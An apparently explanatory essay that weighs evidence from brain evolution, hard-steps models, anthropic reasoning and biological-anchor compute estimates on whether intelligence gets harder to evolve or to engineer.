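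Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, objected that 578 of the skulls were from the last 100 years. Only 23 were between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, and those came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. The two researchers replaced the skulls from each century with their average, so that the large modern collections would not dominate. They found no trend over the last 300,000 or 30,000 years and no change of direction around 3,000 years ago. (They give the same p-value, 0.754, for both trends, which looks like a copying error, but their separate tests for a change of direction also found nothing.)

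Their result doesn't prove that brains stayed the same size. If individual brains vary by about 130 cubic centimetres, an average of 23 skulls is uncertain by about 55 either way. A sample of that size should reveal a fall of 10%, but could easily miss one of 3%. DeSilva's team has since defended its conclusion. In *Human brains have shrunk*, a commentary on that defence, De Caro (2024) says there is little consensus about how brain size has changed.

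The flat trend over 300,000 years also seems to conflict with the growth that Püschel and colleagues found within *Homo sapiens*. Their data end with the last ice age, so both results could be right if brains grew until then and shrank afterwards. The shortage of very old *Homo sapiens* skulls could also explain the difference.

If brains did shrink by 10% in 10,000 years, they shrank by one standard deviation in 400 generations. That would be around 25 times faster than their average growth over the previous three million years. The benefits of larger brains may have stopped outweighing the drawbacks, as Yudkowsky suspects, although technology advanced faster than ever over the same period.

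### One curve and two unknowns

Even a perfect record of ability would not tell us how difficulty changed, because the speed of progress depends on two things:

rate of gain = selection applied × return on selection

The return on selection is low when improvements are hard to find. Skulls can show us, at best, the product of that return and the amount of selection. The two histories in this table produce the same growth in brain size. Both use the rounded values from above and an arbitrary unit of selection.

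| | 3.2 to 1.8 million years ago | 1.8 to 0.2 million years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Observed growth per million years | 250 cm³ | 344 cm³ |
| History A: selection per million years | 100 units | 100 units |
| History A: growth per unit | 2.5 cm³ | 3.4 cm³ |
| History B: selection per million years | 100 units | 400 units |
| History B: growth per unit | 2.5 cm³ | 0.86 cm³ |

In history A, larger brains became about a quarter easier to produce. In history B, they became almost three times harder, but selection grew enough to hide it. If selection then stayed at its latest level and the return changed by the same factor again, growth would rise to 473 cubic centimetres per million years in history A and fall to 118 in history B. Both histories fit the same skulls, but they lead to opposite predictions about the next step.

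Difficulty could have risen without a large change in selection. If we measure brain growth in cubic centimetres, returns fell if selection strengthened by more than 38% between the two periods. If we measure it in percentages, returns fell unless selection weakened by at least a fifth.

The growth formula that Du and colleagues used contains the same product:

size after t generations = initial size × (1 + eβ)^t

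Here β is the strength of selection, measured as the percentage gain in offspring from a 1% larger brain. The other factor, *e*, is evolvability, a measure of the heritable variation available to selection. The calculation uses 0.28 for β, a typical value for physical traits in other species, and 0.006% for *e*, an estimate from living people.

The second number is very uncertain. Evolvability (*e*) is the heritable part of the variance divided by the square of the average. If brain size has a standard deviation of 10% and a heritability of 0.5, *e* is 0.5%, about 80 times higher. The skulls fit both values equally well. At the lower value, individuals with brains 10% larger than average would have needed about 1.7% more offspring to produce the early growth of 41% per million years. At the higher value, 0.02% more would have been enough.

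There are several reasons to think selection on brains did intensify. Yudkowsky points out that the better brain is more likely to decide a competition between two humans than one between two scorpions. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* describes a period from about two million to 700,000 years ago when the pressure hominins faced from each other grew relative to pressure from the rest of nature. Püschel and colleagues suggest that selection was stronger in some species than others, and that larger brains and richer cultures may have reinforced each other. Food that was easier to get could also have made larger brains worth having.

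Direct estimates are scarce. Yudkowsky mentions a 2007 argument by John Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change had sped up as much as a hundredfold since the start of farming. Many of those changes may have helped people digest milk or wheat or live at different latitudes, rather than think better. Hawks's team attributed much of the acceleration to population growth, because more people produce more mutations. Their method also detects recent changes more easily than old ones, which makes it hard to compare rates across long periods.

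Selection probably rose, so Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the apparent acceleration shows improvements getting easier. But he gives too little weight to the possibility of diminishing returns. A gentle decline in returns requires only that selection grew faster than brains did. A steep decline is harder to believe, since selection would have had to rise about 14-fold to hide a tenfold increase in difficulty.

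Brains might even have grown without any selection for brain size. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains grow because some of the genes that enlarge them also affect the development of egg-bearing follicles in the ovaries, which selection favours directly. This happens only under certain conditions, which include a challenging environment and knowledge that seems to build up over generations. In its simplest form, the growth is then

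change in brain = (e × β for brains) + (shared genetic variation × β for follicles)

The brain can grow even when the first term is zero. A model that matches seven species shows that growth in a trait doesn't prove selection for that trait, but it doesn't show that the brain actually grew this way.

### Why only one of these species is left

Yudkowsky also argues, without relying on the shape of the graph, that if improvements had become much harder to find, the leading species would have slowed down and others should have come close to catching up. For example, if full grammar had been much harder to evolve than a protolanguage of words without grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve a protolanguage while our ancestors were still evolving grammar. He contrasts intelligence with poison. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is so far ahead that it has taken over.

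The argument about chimpanzees assumes that they were being selected for the same thing as hominins. Suppose returns diminish strongly, so that ability rises only with the square root of the selection for it. A species with 100 times as much selection would still be ten times as able. Other species catch up only if they are being selected for that ability too, and if Christiano is right, chimpanzees were mostly not being selected for what made hominins successful.

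Hominins are a fairer comparison, and our species had close rivals among them until recently. About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the planet with Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia and at least one small-brained species. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so our species has been without a large-brained rival for less than 1% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Anyone who applied Yudkowsky's test before then would have found another species with a brain about as large as ours.

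By his own reasoning, those rivals should be evidence of diminishing returns. They are weak evidence, though, because Neanderthals and modern humans shared around nine-tenths of their history since the split from chimpanzees, and close relatives are likely to be similar whether or not improvements are getting harder. Brains also seem to have kept growing in both lineages after they separated, which suggests that the last part of the growth was not especially hard to evolve. Some of that growth could have come from genetic variants that both lineages had inherited, though, or from interbreeding.

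The other hominins could have disappeared without a large lead on our side either. Two species that depend on the same limited resources often can't live together indefinitely, which ecologists call competitive exclusion. In the 1930s the biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of single-celled *Paramecium* on the same food, and one of them died out. If one of two equally common hominins left 1% more offspring per generation, it would outnumber the other by 1,000 to one after about 690 generations, or 17,000 years. A small advantage in hunting, cooperation or resistance to disease could have been enough. Huge numbers of poisonous species, by contrast, can coexist because most of them don't compete for the same food and territory.

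Neanderthals may also have disappeared partly because their populations were small and they interbred with a larger population of modern humans. The survival of one species is therefore very weak evidence about how hard it was to evolve a better brain.

### Measuring selection separately

To learn whether returns rose or fell, researchers need to measure selection independently of the growth it caused, which they can do in breeding experiments. The biologists who bred guppies for larger brains knew how strongly they were selecting, so they could calculate how much brain size increased for a given strength of selection. Repeating such an experiment in related species with small and large brains would show whether the return in brain size depends on the starting size. If researchers also tested the animals' learning each generation, they could measure the return in ability.

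In living people, researchers can compare traits or genes with numbers of children. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that genetic variants linked to longer schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, because carriers tended to have fewer children. Selection in a modern society may not resemble selection among foragers, but the result shows that selection on traits linked to thinking can change direction.

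Ancient DNA lets researchers watch variants become more or less common over thousands of years. If *p* is the share of gene copies in the population that are of one variant, and each copy adds an advantage *s*, then approximately

s = [change in ln(p / (1 − p))] / number of generations

A variant that rises from 10% to 50% in 5,000 years, or 200 generations, has an advantage of about 1.1%. The calculation doesn't require knowing what the variant does.

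In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues released an analysis of DNA from 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia during the last 14,000 years and 6,510 living people. They identified 347 places in the genome where selection had very probably changed the frequency of a variant. They also added up the effects of many variants linked today to intelligence test scores, income and schooling, and found that the totals had risen over time.

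Those scores are a doubtful measure of past selection on intelligence. They are based on data from people in modern industrial societies, where a variant might be linked to schooling because it affects health or personality, or because it is more common in better-off families. Selection could have favoured the same variant among early farmers for an unrelated reason. Migration can also change how common a variant is without any selection, and statistical corrections may not remove the whole effect. Even a perfect score would describe only ancient people's genes, and nobody can measure their intelligence directly.

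The largest limit is that fourteen thousand years is only about 0.2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and the brain had reached its present size long before that period began. The oldest hominin nuclear DNA recovered so far is about 430,000 years old and comes from a cave in Spain. DNA breaks down much faster in hot climates, so there is little hope of recovering it from the African hominins whose brains grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago. Proteins in tooth enamel can last for two million years, but they vary too little for researchers to infer how strongly selection acted on the brain.

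## How the fact that we exist to ask biases the evidence

All the fossils and genomes we have studied come from a planet where intelligence evolved, and on a planet where it hadn't, no one would exist to study them. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how far this undermines the argument that engineers should be able to build a human-level mind because evolution produced one without foresight. Even if such minds evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if such minds evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

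This bias affects estimates of how hard it is to evolve intelligence. If evolution succeeds on only one planet in a million, each success takes about a million planets' worth of trials, and counting only the births or computation on Earth would greatly underestimate what evolution needed.

Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding it here is fair evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. If we were undecided between sonar existing on 1% and on 100% of planets with intelligent life, finding it on ours would make the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding intelligence here can't be evidence in the same way, because we could only have evolved on a planet that had it.

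### Rules for reasoning from one's own existence

A naive observer treats Earth as a random planet with life. Philosophers who try to correct this mostly use one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which people usually combine with SSA, observers should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

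Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. By SSA alone, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people would be after tails. By SIA, tails was 100 times as likely as heads before you saw your room number, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number brings the odds back to even.

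Suppose intelligence evolves on either one in ten planets with life or one in a million, and that we initially consider the two equally likely.

| Rule | Odds in favour of "one in ten" |
|---|---|
| Earth is a random planet with life | 100,000 to 1 |
| SSA, among evolved intelligent beings | 1 to 1 |
| SSA with SIA | 100,000 to 1 |

The middle row assumes a universe large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere under either hypothesis. The self-indication assumption (SIA) brings back the naive answer because the hypothesis that intelligence evolves more easily produces 100,000 times as many observers.

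SIA's confidence leads to conclusions that are hard to accept. Under SIA, even someone with other evidence that made extreme rarity a trillion trillion times more likely would have to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that rare. Someone who gave any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. SIA doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if it evolved quickly everywhere, fewer observers would find themselves on an old planet under an apparently empty sky. But SIA rules out extreme difficulty almost regardless of the biological evidence, which is a good reason to distrust it here.

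SSA also has a weakness, because its answer can change with the choice of group. If the group is evolved intelligent beings, biological evidence can still matter. The dates of the major steps in evolution remain informative despite the selection effect, as do abilities that evolved outside our own line of ancestry.

### Picking locks against the clock

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter first used the timing of our evolution to argue about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence took over four billion years to appear on Earth, and under current models the warming Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in roughly one billion more. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than a star's lifetime, we should have found ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically took much longer, only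 lucky planets would ever produce it, often after much of their habitable time had passed. He preferred the second explanation, and proposed that our ancestors had passed one or two hard steps, which are transitions expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable.

Shulman and Bostrom quote Robin Hanson's example of someone who has an hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. In those, the two easiest locks take about their usual time and the third takes 12 minutes on average. The fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each, although the fifth is ten times harder, and about 14 minutes remain at the end. Replacing the hardest lock with one that normally takes a million years would hardly change these averages.

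The algebra is short. Suppose each step has a constant chance λ of happening per year once the previous step is complete, and the planet stays habitable for a time *T*. The probability density for a series of waits t₁, t₂, and so on up to tₙ is

λ₁e^(−λ₁t₁) × λ₂e^(−λ₂t₂) × … × λₙe^(−λₙtₙ)

For a hard step, λ*T* is far below 1, so each exponential stays close to 1. The whole expression is then nearly λ₁λ₂…λₙ for any combination of waits that fits into *T*, so all such combinations are about equally likely. The values of λ affect how many planets succeed, but not when the steps happen on the planets that do. The dates of the steps look like *n* times picked uniformly at random from the habitable period and put in order.

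The chance that at least one of the steps falls in a given window of length *w* is then

1 − (1 − w/T)^n

With five steps in 5.5 billion habitable years, this comes to about 0.6% for a 6.5-million-year window and about 8% for a 90-million-year window.

The same formula gives the chance that any particular gap between steps is shorter than *w*. The average gap is *T*/(*n* + 1), or 0.92 billion years here, and the time left over at the end follows the same distribution as the gaps. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, used this result to argue that life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily, because on a planet where all the steps happened, the first can come early even if it hardly ever happens on planets in general.

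The leftover time also limits how many hard steps there can have been. If 4.4 billion of the 5.5 billion years have passed, and all *n* steps happen within the 5.5 billion, the chance that they would all be complete by now is 0.8^n. That is 33% for five steps, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Watson (2008) made a best guess of about four. Carter's original figure was lower because he expected Earth to stay habitable for the Sun's full ten billion years.

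### Whether becoming human was a hard step

Yudkowsky concludes from this reasoning that the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to contain a hard step. He considers a hard step improbable, though not quite impossible, even in the 50 million years he puts between mouse-like ancestors and humans. (The lines leading to mice and humans probably split closer to 90 million years ago.) On this view, selection effects may hide great difficulty in the origin of life or of complex cells, but the later evolution from mouse-like ancestors to humans was about as easy as it looks.

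Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to make the more cautious claim that there was probably *at most one* hard step after the split from chimpanzees. Shulman's talk extends this claim to all the time since primates appeared. Even one hard step would matter a great deal. Carter's own two candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and what he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development".

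The figure of 0.6% applies to a window chosen without regard to when observers exist. The last few million years are not such a window if human intelligence was the last hard step, because nobody could ask the question until that step had happened. Observers would then always find the step recent, however long it had taken. A second hard step in the same period would be surprising. If the fifth step has just happened, the other four fall at random in the previous 4.4 billion years, and the chance that one of them lies in the last 6.5 million years is again about 0.6%.

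To rule out the single step, Yudkowsky needs to know how long it took to occur after its prerequisites first existed. The split from chimpanzees marks when our closest surviving relatives branched off, not when those prerequisites appeared. If chimpanzees and bonobos had died out, we would count from the earlier split with gorillas, even though becoming human would have been just as hard.

The table gives the chance, under the same five-step model, that the final wait would be no longer than each interval. The evolutionary markers show roughly how far back each interval goes, and they are not established dates for the prerequisites.

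| Length of the wait | Evolutionary marker | Chance of a wait this short or shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million years | Split from chimpanzees | 0.6% |
| 20 million years | Early apes | 1.8% |
| 90 million years | Common ancestor with mice | 8% |
| 300 million years | Common ancestor with crows | 24% |
| 560 million years | Common ancestor with octopuses | 42% |

If the last step needed an ape's hands and social life as well as its brain, the wait for it was probably short, and Yudkowsky's argument is strong. A hard step would be about equally likely to happen at any time in the remaining billion years, so most planets where it happened would have had ape-like animals for hundreds of millions of years beforehand. But if many kinds of animal could have taken the step, the wait began when the first of them could have. If that was 300 million years ago, the timing is weak evidence either way.

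Disasters complicate the inference. If some catastrophe wiped out every suitable animal about once in 20 million years, and new ones soon evolved, then in the cases where the step succeeded, the wait would average about 20 million years no matter how hard the step was. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) studies this kind of effect. Shulman and Bostrom think the effect is much weaker at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer time also gives the steps more chances to happen. The last mass extinction was 66 million years ago, so disasters better explain a short interval since the first mice than a short one since the first apes.

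### Intelligence outside our own ancestry

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find a path to intelligence among their own ancestors, but it doesn't guarantee that intelligence will also evolve in other lineages, such as that of crows. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with elephants to about 100 million years ago and our last common ancestor with crows to about 300 million. They date our last common ancestor with octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, to at least 560 million years ago.

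All three lineages later produced animals with impressive abilities. Octopuses use tools and have good memories. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection. If evolving this much intelligence from a simple nervous system required extraordinary luck, it would be very unlikely to have happened several times on one planet.

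The evidence covers the middle of the path, from the first simple nervous systems to animals roughly as clever as apes. It doesn't cover the origin of nerve cells, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once. (Some biologists think comb jellies, a group of simple sea animals, evolved theirs separately.) It also doesn't cover the last stretch, because no crow or octopus has become nearly as capable as a human. Shulman's talk leaves three possibilities open: the whole path may be fairly easy, a hard step may separate clever animals from humans, or the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on.

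That last possibility would be hard to detect from dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and usually can't develop into anything clever. Each planet would then get one chance at a suitable design, and the planets that got one would show no sign of a long wait. Eyes show how a shared inheritance can help later evolution. Eyes with quite different structures evolved in many lineages, but all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had.

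Clever animals may also solve similar problems with methods that don't lead to human-level intelligence. A chess program can beat every human, but its programmers can't easily adapt it to other kinds of thinking. If a crow's brain is limited in the same way, its evolution is poor evidence about how hard human minds are to evolve.

Two 2025 studies of bird, mammal and reptile brains bear on this worry. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues compared developing brains in chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals both have circuits that pass information from the senses through a series of processing stations. They found that the neurons in corresponding stations form at different times and in different regions of the embryo, which suggests that the two groups evolved similar circuits independently. Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and colleagues compared cell types across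 birds, mammals and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, were shared, and so were the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Excitatory neurons elsewhere had diverged considerably.

So birds and mammals probably inherited many of the same parts and independently arranged some of them into similar circuits. This makes it less likely that mammals' circuits were a one-time stroke of luck. It doesn't rule out luck in the parts they inherited, and the studies cover how sensory circuits and cell types develop, not how the animals reason. Octopuses are better evidence about inherited luck, because their last common ancestor with us had much less of a brain.

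The absence of a second human-like species is weak evidence about how hard human-like intelligence is to evolve, as is the disappearance of the other hominins, for much the same reason. If the first species to become the dominant toolmaker usually prevents a second, most civilisations would have no equals on their own planet even if intelligence like theirs evolved easily.

### A history without hard steps

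In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues extend that idea to the whole history of life. They consider five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These steps are thought improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for that. The first organisms to make a change may have used up the opportunity for others, or transformed the environment so that the change could not happen again. Earlier organisms may also have made the same change and died out without leaving recognisable fossils.

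Plant cells show how easily evidence of a second success could disappear. The green structures inside them descend from bacteria that an ancient cell absorbed over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures in the same way, from a different bacterium, only about 90 to 140 million years ago. Researchers know of just three *Paulinella* species that have them. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

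Mills and colleagues propose that the environment explains why humans appeared so late. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of today's level of oxygen, and the air has reliably contained that much only for the last 400 million years or so. Open fires need about 88%, a level the air probably reached at around the same time. For roughly the first 91% of Earth's history, then, humans could not have lived here however quickly evolution worked. Carter had said it was hard to think of any reason for such a long delay. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to his model but don't claim to have disproved it.

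In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any one of the known transitions might have been delayed until conditions were right. But the gaps between them are roughly equal, and about as long as the time Earth has left, which he thinks would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He also notes that the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilisations visible from far away arise about once per million galaxies, so something must stop almost every planet from producing one. If there were no hard steps behind us, most planets must either have become permanently unsuitable early on or face an enormous obstacle after life there reaches our level.

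The argument from equal gaps is weaker than it sounds, because hard steps produce equal gaps only on average, and the gaps on any single planet should vary a great deal. Mills and colleagues calculate that the intervals between their five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years and that the shortest is at least half a billion. If the five dates were random points in 5.5 billion years, all four gaps would be at least half a billion years long only about one time in ten. So the candidates are, if anything, spaced a little too evenly for the model. Neither side should make much of this, since several of the dates are uncertain by hundreds of millions of years and people chose the candidates knowing roughly when they happened.

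The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is a better objection, but it can't show that the barrier lay between apes and humans rather than elsewhere on the path from dead matter to interstellar travel. The environmental explanation is also least helpful for the stretch from apes to humans. Oxygen levels suitable for people came some 400 million years before people did, which leaves ample time for a hard step in the evolution of brains. Mills and colleagues point out that many animals share the components of human intelligence. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates generally, and that our own species then drove the other lineages to extinction. That is plausible for Neanderthals, but they shared most of our ancestry, so they barely count as a separate case.

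Astronomers may eventually be able to test parts of the dispute. If many Earth-like planets have oxygen in their atmospheres, photosynthesis was probably not a hard step. Testing whether the later steps were easy too would require looking for signs of technology, which Mills and colleagues expect to be common on such planets once they are old enough.

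## Whether what was hard for evolution is hard for engineers

Even if natural selection turned apes into humans fairly easily, engineers might struggle with the same step, because they search in a different way. Yudkowsky argues that the step should be easier for engineers, because they can imagine a whole design, foresee problems and change it before building anything, while natural selection can only favour changes that already help.

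Yudkowsky's example is the wheel. A freely rotating wheel is very efficient, and one turns inside ATP synthase, a molecule that makes the fuel that cells run on. Yet evolution has produced such wheels only a handful of times, because they are hard to reach through a series of useful intermediate forms. Engineers don't have this difficulty. He concludes that engineers' difficulty curve should stay below evolution's, although evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

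The claim is safest if difficulty means the number of trials. Engineers can imitate natural selection by changing programs at random and keeping the best ones, so with a suitable test they shouldn't need more trials than evolution did. But each trial takes them money and time, so if difficulty is measured in either, their curve could still rise above evolution's in places.

### From *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*

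Yudkowsky imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI that is as intelligent as *Homo erectus* but still too weak to help much with its own development. He would be astonished if they then needed another 90 years to match *Homo sapiens*.

Evolution took roughly 600 million years to get from the first neurons to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get from there to modern humans. Engineers who covered the first stretch in 80 years would have worked 7.5 million times faster than evolution. At the same speed, the second stretch would take them about three months. If selection on brains had been 100 times stronger in the second stretch, that stretch would take them 24 years. It would take them 90 years only if their speed advantage over evolution shrank by a factor of 375.

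That could happen without breaking Yudkowsky's rule. Covering 1.8 million years of evolution in 90 years is still 20,000 times faster, so the engineers' curve would stay below evolution's but have a different shape. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible but improbable, because nobody has evidence for that particular irregularity. He adds that the two curves are bound to differ irregularly somewhere, so we should take an outcome more seriously if many different irregularities would lead to it.

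He also argues from anatomy. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* would already have built nearly everything in a human brain. He compares human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake, and would be surprised if engineers who could build a chimpanzee's mind then failed to build a human one.

This assumes that engineers first build the kind of general intelligence that evolution had reached by *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky points out that an AI with that level of general intelligence might be far better at programming than the level suggests, and so might improve itself anyway. Engineers might also match *Homo erectus* on most tasks by methods as narrow as a chess program's, which don't extend to what humans do. If someone from the future told him that reaching the level of *Homo erectus* had taken as long as getting from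 there to human level, he would guess that engineers had used such narrow methods.

### What evolution had that engineers lack

Natural selection is slow, but it involved an enormous number of trials at once. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Those creatures lived in a real environment, whereas engineers who wanted to repeat the process would have to simulate both the animals' brains and some kind of world to test them in.

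Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate the brains alone. They assumed that 10^25 neurons were alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects, for a billion years. Simulating them all in a single year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, though their figures for a single neuron imply a lower end of 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10^16, and another century of growth at the usual rate would not have closed the gap.

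A close copy of nature is probably not the best place to evolve intelligence, and simulating a world with perfect physical accuracy would take far too much computing power. Engineers could instead set a series of gradually harder reasoning tests. They could also avoid much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, or the same lethal mutations arising repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom say that this could reduce the computing power needed by five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

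Some steps may have been easy only for evolution. Nerve cells descend from cells that could already grow, divide and exchange chemical signals, so much useful machinery existed before the first brain. Engineers have to find substitutes for some of this machinery, but they can skip other parts, such as the cell's energy supply, because computers run on electricity.

### All of evolution as a yardstick

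Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of estimate into a forecast. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world economy. She used six estimates, each based on a different biological quantity. One was the computation that all animals' brains have performed since neurons first appeared, roughly 10^16 seconds ago. She assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which performs about 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at a time:

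10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 operations

Cotra thought there was a 10% chance that this estimate was the right guide, and a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough, even with 2020 methods.

She also gave a reason to think the figure is far too high. AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 operations to train, fewer than all those brains performed in one second. If evolution were a good guide to how much computation is needed, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

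The total could also be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined the calculation in 2023 and arrived at an upper bound of 2 × 10^40, but including the simulated world could easily change the total by more than their correction did.

Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits. But a large enough amount of computation guarantees success only if engineers know where to search. In *Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin*, Lin objects that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a good enough one and is practical to search. The total computation evolution used is therefore only a reasonable guess at a limit.

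Very little of the 10^41 operations went into turning apes into humans. Suppose 100,000 hominins were alive at any time since the split from chimpanzees, each with a brain that performed 10^15 operations per second, Cotra's estimate for a human. Together they would have performed about 2 × 10^34 operations, a five-millionth of the total. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of cake and icing, unless Earth was unusually lucky.

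### The genome as a yardstick

Another of Cotra's estimates starts from the 750 megabytes in the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, which is a much smaller search than one among all possible brains. Perhaps engineers could do the same with an AI that has only 750 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The training would then take

operations per second × seconds per trial × number of trials

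Cotra assumed that the AI would perform 10^16 operations per second, ten times as many as a human brain. Each trial would last between one and 32 years of the AI's experience, because natural selection depends on how an animal fares over something like a lifetime. Her middle estimate was 3 × 10^33 operations, or roughly two billion trials of five years each.

She doubted that researchers could build such a system soon. Each parameter in an ordinary neural network is used in 1 to 100 operations at each step, but here it would have to be used in millions. They would have to learn how the genome builds a brain, or invent something equally compact. Mice have genomes about as long as ours, so by the same reasoning it should have cost only about $2 million to train a small model to learn new video games as well as a person does, but nobody had managed that by 2020. She also gave this estimate a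 10% chance, mostly as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training would have to be on long tasks.

Only about 60 to 80 of the 750 megabytes seem to do anything. Using 70 instead would cut her estimate by a factor of six or seven, which is small compared with her other uncertainties.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Yudkowsky compares engineers with evolution at the same level of intelligence, and his argument doesn't depend on whether the engineers' work gets harder as they progress. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it does. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving from 1971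 to 2014, but the research needed to maintain their pace rose 18-fold.

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit, the algorithm runs only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

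These are good reasons to doubt that progress will accelerate forever, but the chip figures are less discouraging than they seem. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or 21 to 22 times between 1971 and 2014. Research rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. An AI that designed its own chips could keep up that pace if each doubling enabled it to do 14% more research. Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent from 1972 to 2022, although the number of transistors on the best chips rose that much. But that increase is only about 25 doublings, and keeping pace for 25 doublings would require research to rise only about 30-fold.

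Whether gains are linear also depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of about ten to one, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against the original version multiply by about ten each time.

Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring a general law from one case, the gap between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that growth at one point on a curve doesn't tell us how long it will last. This objection applies equally to anyone who extrapolates from apes and humans to minds far beyond ours. In the published version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad allows that research productivity may hold steady or even rise at first. The argument is therefore mainly about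 progress well past the human level, and less about whether engineers will reach that level.

### What has happened since 2020

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecast with later estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Both are for growth in "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's figures, which rely partly on projections, give 10.7-fold. Computation itself grew about 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

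Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She expected slower progress on transformative AI, about 1.3-fold a year. But image recognition was a fairly easy problem by then, and researchers had more room to improve the most advanced systems.

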